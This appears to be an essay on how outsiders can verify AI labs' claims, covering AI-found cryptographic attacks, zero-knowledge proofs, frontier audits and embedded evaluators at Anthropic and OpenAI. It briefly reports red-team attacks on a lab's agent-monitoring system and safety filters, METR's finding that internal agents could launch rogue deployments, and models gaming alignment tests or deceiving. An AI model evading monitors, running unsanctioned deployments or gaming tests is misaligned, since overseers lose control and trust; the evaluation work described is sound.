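In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, both found with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could release the details safely. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that one attack was far easier to verify than the other.

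The first attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. HAWK's designers had published a deliberately weakened version as a challenge, and Anthropic's code broke it in a few hours. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key and signs messages of their choice. The attack would still take far too long to break HAWK at full strength, but it roughly halves the number of bits of security. Green thought it had very likely ended HAWK's chances of becoming a standard.

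The other attack was on a seven-round version of AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted data. Full AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds. The attack needs about 2^105 messages that the victim has encrypted with the secret key. A machine producing a billion billion of those every second would need more than a million years to make them. Nobody will ever test the attack by running it, so people have to check the analysis on paper. Green wasn't sure that the attack's modest advantage over a 2013 one would survive if someone worked out every detail.

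A machine-checked proof can remove some of the need to trust a lab that announces a mathematical result. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier steps and the basic rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. This is very useful when models can produce arguments faster than experts can read them. Green found that models are much better at producing plausible results than correct ones, and he called verification the bottleneck.

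The program can't check whether the theorem means what its author claims. Suppose someone announces a proof that every cipher of a certain type is breakable, but mistakenly defines the type so that no cipher belongs to it. The program will accept the proof because the theorem is true, but the theorem is worthless because it applies to no cipher. Green warned that an expert often has to read the statement for this reason. But reading a one-page statement is much less work than checking a hundred-page proof, and skeptics can do it themselves.

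Machine-checked proofs and working attacks are good evidence of what AI can do in mathematics and code, where an answer can be checked without knowing anything about its author. But most safety warnings, such as "this model would help a novice make a biological weapon", can't be written as theorems in a proof language like Lean. Proofs and attacks also have little bearing on whether a model would escape its operators' control.

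### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

By late November people were speculating that AI labs had made discoveries in cryptography that were too dangerous to publish. On 28 November the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) gave a reason in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* to suspect that the labs weren't withholding any breakthroughs in encryption. A week later two labs announced that they had been withholding something.

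The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. Because these are mathematical weaknesses and not coding mistakes, a software update to the existing methods would not simply remove them. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

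In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) writes that the statement strongly suggested no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent. But the reassurance is as hard to check as the warning, because outsiders don't know which methods are affected, by how much, or what an attack would cost. The advice to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography suggests that the problem is in the older methods it will replace, such as RSA and elliptic curves, but that is a guess.

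The government provides some corroboration. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems, in an announcement that the companies say referred to their discoveries. US authorities had also concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA employs specialists who can judge such findings, so it is very unlikely that the labs made them up. But the public must still trust the NSA, whose unexplained seeds worried people for a quarter of a century. That suspicion faded only when somebody published an explanation anyone could test.

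The companies' own behaviour is a little easier to observe. Both say they are bringing forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Outsiders will be able to check part of this, because they can see which cryptographic methods a company's public servers offer when a browser connects. The switch is weak evidence about the secret findings, though, because a careful company would do the same just to prepare for quantum computers.

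### What could the labs show safely?

The simplest step would be for each lab to publish a hash of its technical write-up combined with a random string. The statement includes no such hash. A hash would give attackers nothing useful, and if the labs later published the documents, everyone could see what they had known in December and whether both had found the same thing. It would not reveal the discovery dates the labs want to hide, because it shows only that a document existed by the time the hash was published. But it would not help readers judge the warning until the documents were released.

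Outside cryptographers could get an immediate answer by publishing a new public key and challenging the labs to forge a signature that matches it. Success would prove that the labs had an attack without revealing how it works. The labs could do this only if the attack is practical to run, and their assurance that there is no immediate threat suggests that it may not be. A weakened key, like the one HAWK's designers provided, might work instead. Either way, the labs would have to reveal which method they can attack, which would show rivals and criminals where to look.

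If nobody can run the attack, the labs could try a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball, and wants to prove to Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

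Google used this kind of proof in March 2026 to prove, without publishing the algorithm, that it had found a better way for a future quantum computer to break a form of elliptic curve cryptography. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Google claimed the algorithm needed only 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum information) and somewhat more than two million uses of a certain logical operation. Experts had thought the attack would take at least 20 times as many qubits.

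A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan discovered that Google's system could also "prove" false claims, including the impossible claim that the attack needed none of those logical operations. Google's researchers repaired the system in mid-April. The algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Ryan's discovery doesn't mean that Google's claim was false, and the fact that outsiders could test the proof and find the flaw counts in favour of this kind of proof. But the proof is complicated software, and readers who can't examine it have to trust the people who do. Bischoff also notes that other scientists can't build on a result without seeing the method.

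Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks some secrecy is justified, but not secrecy about the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, because other researchers can find a mathematical weakness even if the first person to discover it keeps quiet.

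Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in their statement to defend their research. The article supports both doing the research and withholding the details for now. But Goldwasser also writes that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to open inquiry, independent peer review and attempts by rivals to break it, and the secret findings have not yet been publicly examined in that way. The labs' statement gives no date or condition for publishing them. Responsible disclosure usually has a deadline, and the labs could set one too, for example by promising to publish once the most important systems have moved to the new standards.

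## What makes an outside evaluator independent enough to convince skeptics?

Labs can't safely publish some of their evidence, and cryptographic proofs cover very little of it. Someone outside the lab therefore has to inspect that evidence and tell others what they found.

To convince skeptics, an outside evaluator needs enough access to find what the lab would rather not show, and enough expertise to recognise it. They must be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion, and their income shouldn't depend on avoiding one. It also matters who chose them, because a lab that can pick from ten honest evaluators can still pick the most sympathetic.

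Evaluators who meet all these conditions are hard to find. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked at a lab or have friends at one. Someone with no connection to the industry would be more independent but might not notice a badly designed test.

### What stays hidden without access

Outsiders know least about the models that labs use for their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models. A misaligned model doing this work could distort safety research or corrupt its successor's training data. California's SB 53 requires quarterly risk summaries that cover internal use, but it doesn't specify which facts about that use developers must disclose.

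Outsiders usually can't tell how long these models work without a human steering them, or what share of changes to a lab's training process experts review. They don't know how much of the lab's computing power goes to internal models, or whether anyone has seriously tried to make a model fool its monitors. Charnock and colleagues want labs to publish summaries of this information and give the details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements.

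They accept that labs have good reasons for some secrecy. Figures on computing power could reveal a lab's research plans and push competitors to speed up, and a full description of a monitoring system could help a misaligned model evade it. Other details might just be embarrassing, and an inspector could find a lab's practices alarming even under a confidentiality agreement.

Outside evaluators with greater access have already found problems that no customer could have found. In March 2026, a METR employee finished a three-week attack on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI.

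### A proposal for auditing frontier labs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed making inspections like these routine. Auditors with deep access to private information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

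The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

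Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but only the highest level would fully answer a skeptic who suspects a lab of hiding results. The levels still make it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough one.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors could study a model's internals, the training process, governance records and how the company divides its computing power, and could interview staff. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive even for them to read, but readers would then have to trust the summary as well as the auditor.

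Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days.

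To limit conflicts of interest, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between labs and auditing firms would have to wait before starting a new job. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

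The proposal is less definite about who should pay auditors. It notes the danger of letting a company pay its own, but calls for urgent work on alternatives instead of settling on one. Some of its authors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI has since engaged all three as assessors, which made those authors' conflicts of interest more direct.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

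OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But METR sometimes had to submit its reports to companies for approval. In the survey of economists and the public, a company's right to review results reduced trust in a study more than any other conflict of interest.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work at the company as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access inside a lab. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer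 data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements also set the scope of each assessment and include procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

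The assessors' announcements show what an agreed scope means in practice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. The team will look for such attempts during training, testing and internal use, and check whether the models' written reasoning would reveal them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site, judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

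Researchers complained that OpenAI's safety programme was much more restrictive than what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he noted that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

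A narrow scope can be sensible, because six people may learn more by investigating one clear question than by looking around a company without one. But an assessor studying tests for deception may then have no right to pursue a security problem they come across.

Labs also have reason to worry about how well outsiders protect secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. OpenAI reduces this risk by making its assessors work on site in a secure environment.

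Government institutes have an advantage because labs neither appoint nor pay them. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own results for Claude Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways past the filters, and the labs strengthened the filters in response. However, governments also have conflicts of interest, because they buy AI and want their own AI industries to succeed. The US government has also fought publicly with Anthropic, which could make people doubt its verdict on the company, favourable or not.

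The table compares these arrangements with the auditing proposal:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Payment | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the lab's own risk assessors | No veto, but redactions in set categories | No cash, but free use of models | By Anthropic |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR has | More limited than METR's rights | They should hold no equity in Anthropic | By Anthropic |
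| OpenAI's four assessors | On site, within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and request delays | METR takes no cash; Apollo generally charges a market fee | By OpenAI |
| Government institutes | What labs agree to share | The UK institute has published its own results | From public funds | By governments |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Private records, training processes and staff, depending on the level | Public summary, with the full report for the board | Undecided | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors |

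The arrangements differ most in access and publication rights. In both companies' programmes, the lab chose its evaluators.

### What METR has published so far

METR tried a less restrictive arrangement earlier in the year. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such a deployment very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to become substantially easier within months.

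The companies had no right to approve METR's report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. Suppose METR had examined eight companies, four of them with serious problems, and three of those four had quietly left. Its report could still have been accurate, but it would have described five companies, only one of them with serious problems.

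METR acknowledged these weaknesses but stood by its conclusions. It wrote that it had offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions because it needed good working relationships. It also said it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

METR published the most detailed result on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI did much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power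 and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

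In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare that statement with the private version of the same report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

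The line mattered because Anthropic's safety framework uses a similar measure, two years of progress in one year, as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

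METR therefore did more than endorse what Anthropic had told it. But its disagreement is fairly weak evidence of independence, because a faster pace also supported the case for slowing down that Anthropic's chief executive had made in September. The flaws METR's employee found in Anthropic's monitoring are better evidence, since no company would want to publicize them.

Readers had to take much of the November assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October, two months into the work. METR could disclose that the redactions affected its key evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could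 and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly where the gap was.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He suggested that Congress demand the full version. Some legislators could then check METR's reasoning without the evidence reaching Anthropic's competitors.

Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for auditors at all. *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, argues that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that someone could verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may just have learned to game them. Cotra doesn't want safety standards to depend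 on evaluators' private judgment. If researchers could see the evidence, they could argue about what it means, as they do in other sciences.

### Friends, funders and continued access

The blogger SE Gyges, the harshest critic of the Anthropic arrangement, answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges begins with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a research centre that hosts some lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably fail the legal standard for accountants.

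Friendship and a shared outlook could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Friends may go easy on a lab's mistakes, so a skeptic should be most careful when METR clears Anthropic of something. But METR also exists partly because its founders and staff fear that people could lose control of AI. If METR confirms one of Anthropic's warnings, someone who thinks both groups exaggerate the danger will learn less from that than someone who considers METR neutral.

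A lab could answer this objection by giving access to evaluators who don't share its outlook. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which campaigned against restrictions on open models. One of Hugging Face's co-founders also signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Hugging Face's confirmation of a warning would impress many developers who distrust METR. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

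Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. But it uses a lot of free model access, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges traces another $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. That connection is real but indirect, and METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could survive without any single grant of that size, but would find it much harder to study unreleased models without the labs' cooperation.

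The need for continued access is therefore a more serious problem than cash. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges expects METR's staff to know that Anthropic could remove them. METR has some protection because expelling its staff after a critical report would be a scandal. But an evaluator could still soften a judgment to preserve the relationship, a pressure METR itself described, and readers would see nothing unusual.

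METR is also small. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. A small team can investigate one well-chosen question, as METR did with research speed, but it can't vouch for a whole company.

This could give labs a reputation they haven't earned. A customer who hears that OpenAI has embedded assessors may assume that the assessors have approved its models, when one team is only examining a set of internal tests. Apollo Research addressed this by insisting on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right helps people who read the evaluator's report more than those who see only the lab's announcement.

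### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Environmental auditing provides unusually good evidence about how evaluators are chosen and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative on 473 factories over two years.

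About half the factories, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. The others each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then went back to a random sample of factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, probably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so their honesty depended on incentives as well as character.

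The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. It does show that a fee can corrupt an audit even when it doesn't formally depend on the verdict. The factory paid the auditor regardless of the findings, but it could hire someone else the next year.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally charges clients a fair market price, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of it. These rules are sensible, but the one about fees would not have excluded Gujarat's auditors. METR avoids the problem with fees, but a lab that dislikes its conclusions can still invite another evaluator next time.

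The labs could copy Gujarat by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign evaluators. This would work better if there were more qualified groups to choose from. With only a handful, a lab could often guess which one would be assigned, and every evaluator would expect to need that lab's cooperation again soon.

Repeat checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Two honest teams could study the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is. Brinsa notes that even in METR's assessment of Anthropic, most but not all of the staff involved agreed with the estimate of a doubled pace. But a second team could still check whether the first had described the private data accurately, and whether the evidence Anthropic redacted supported METR's published conclusions.
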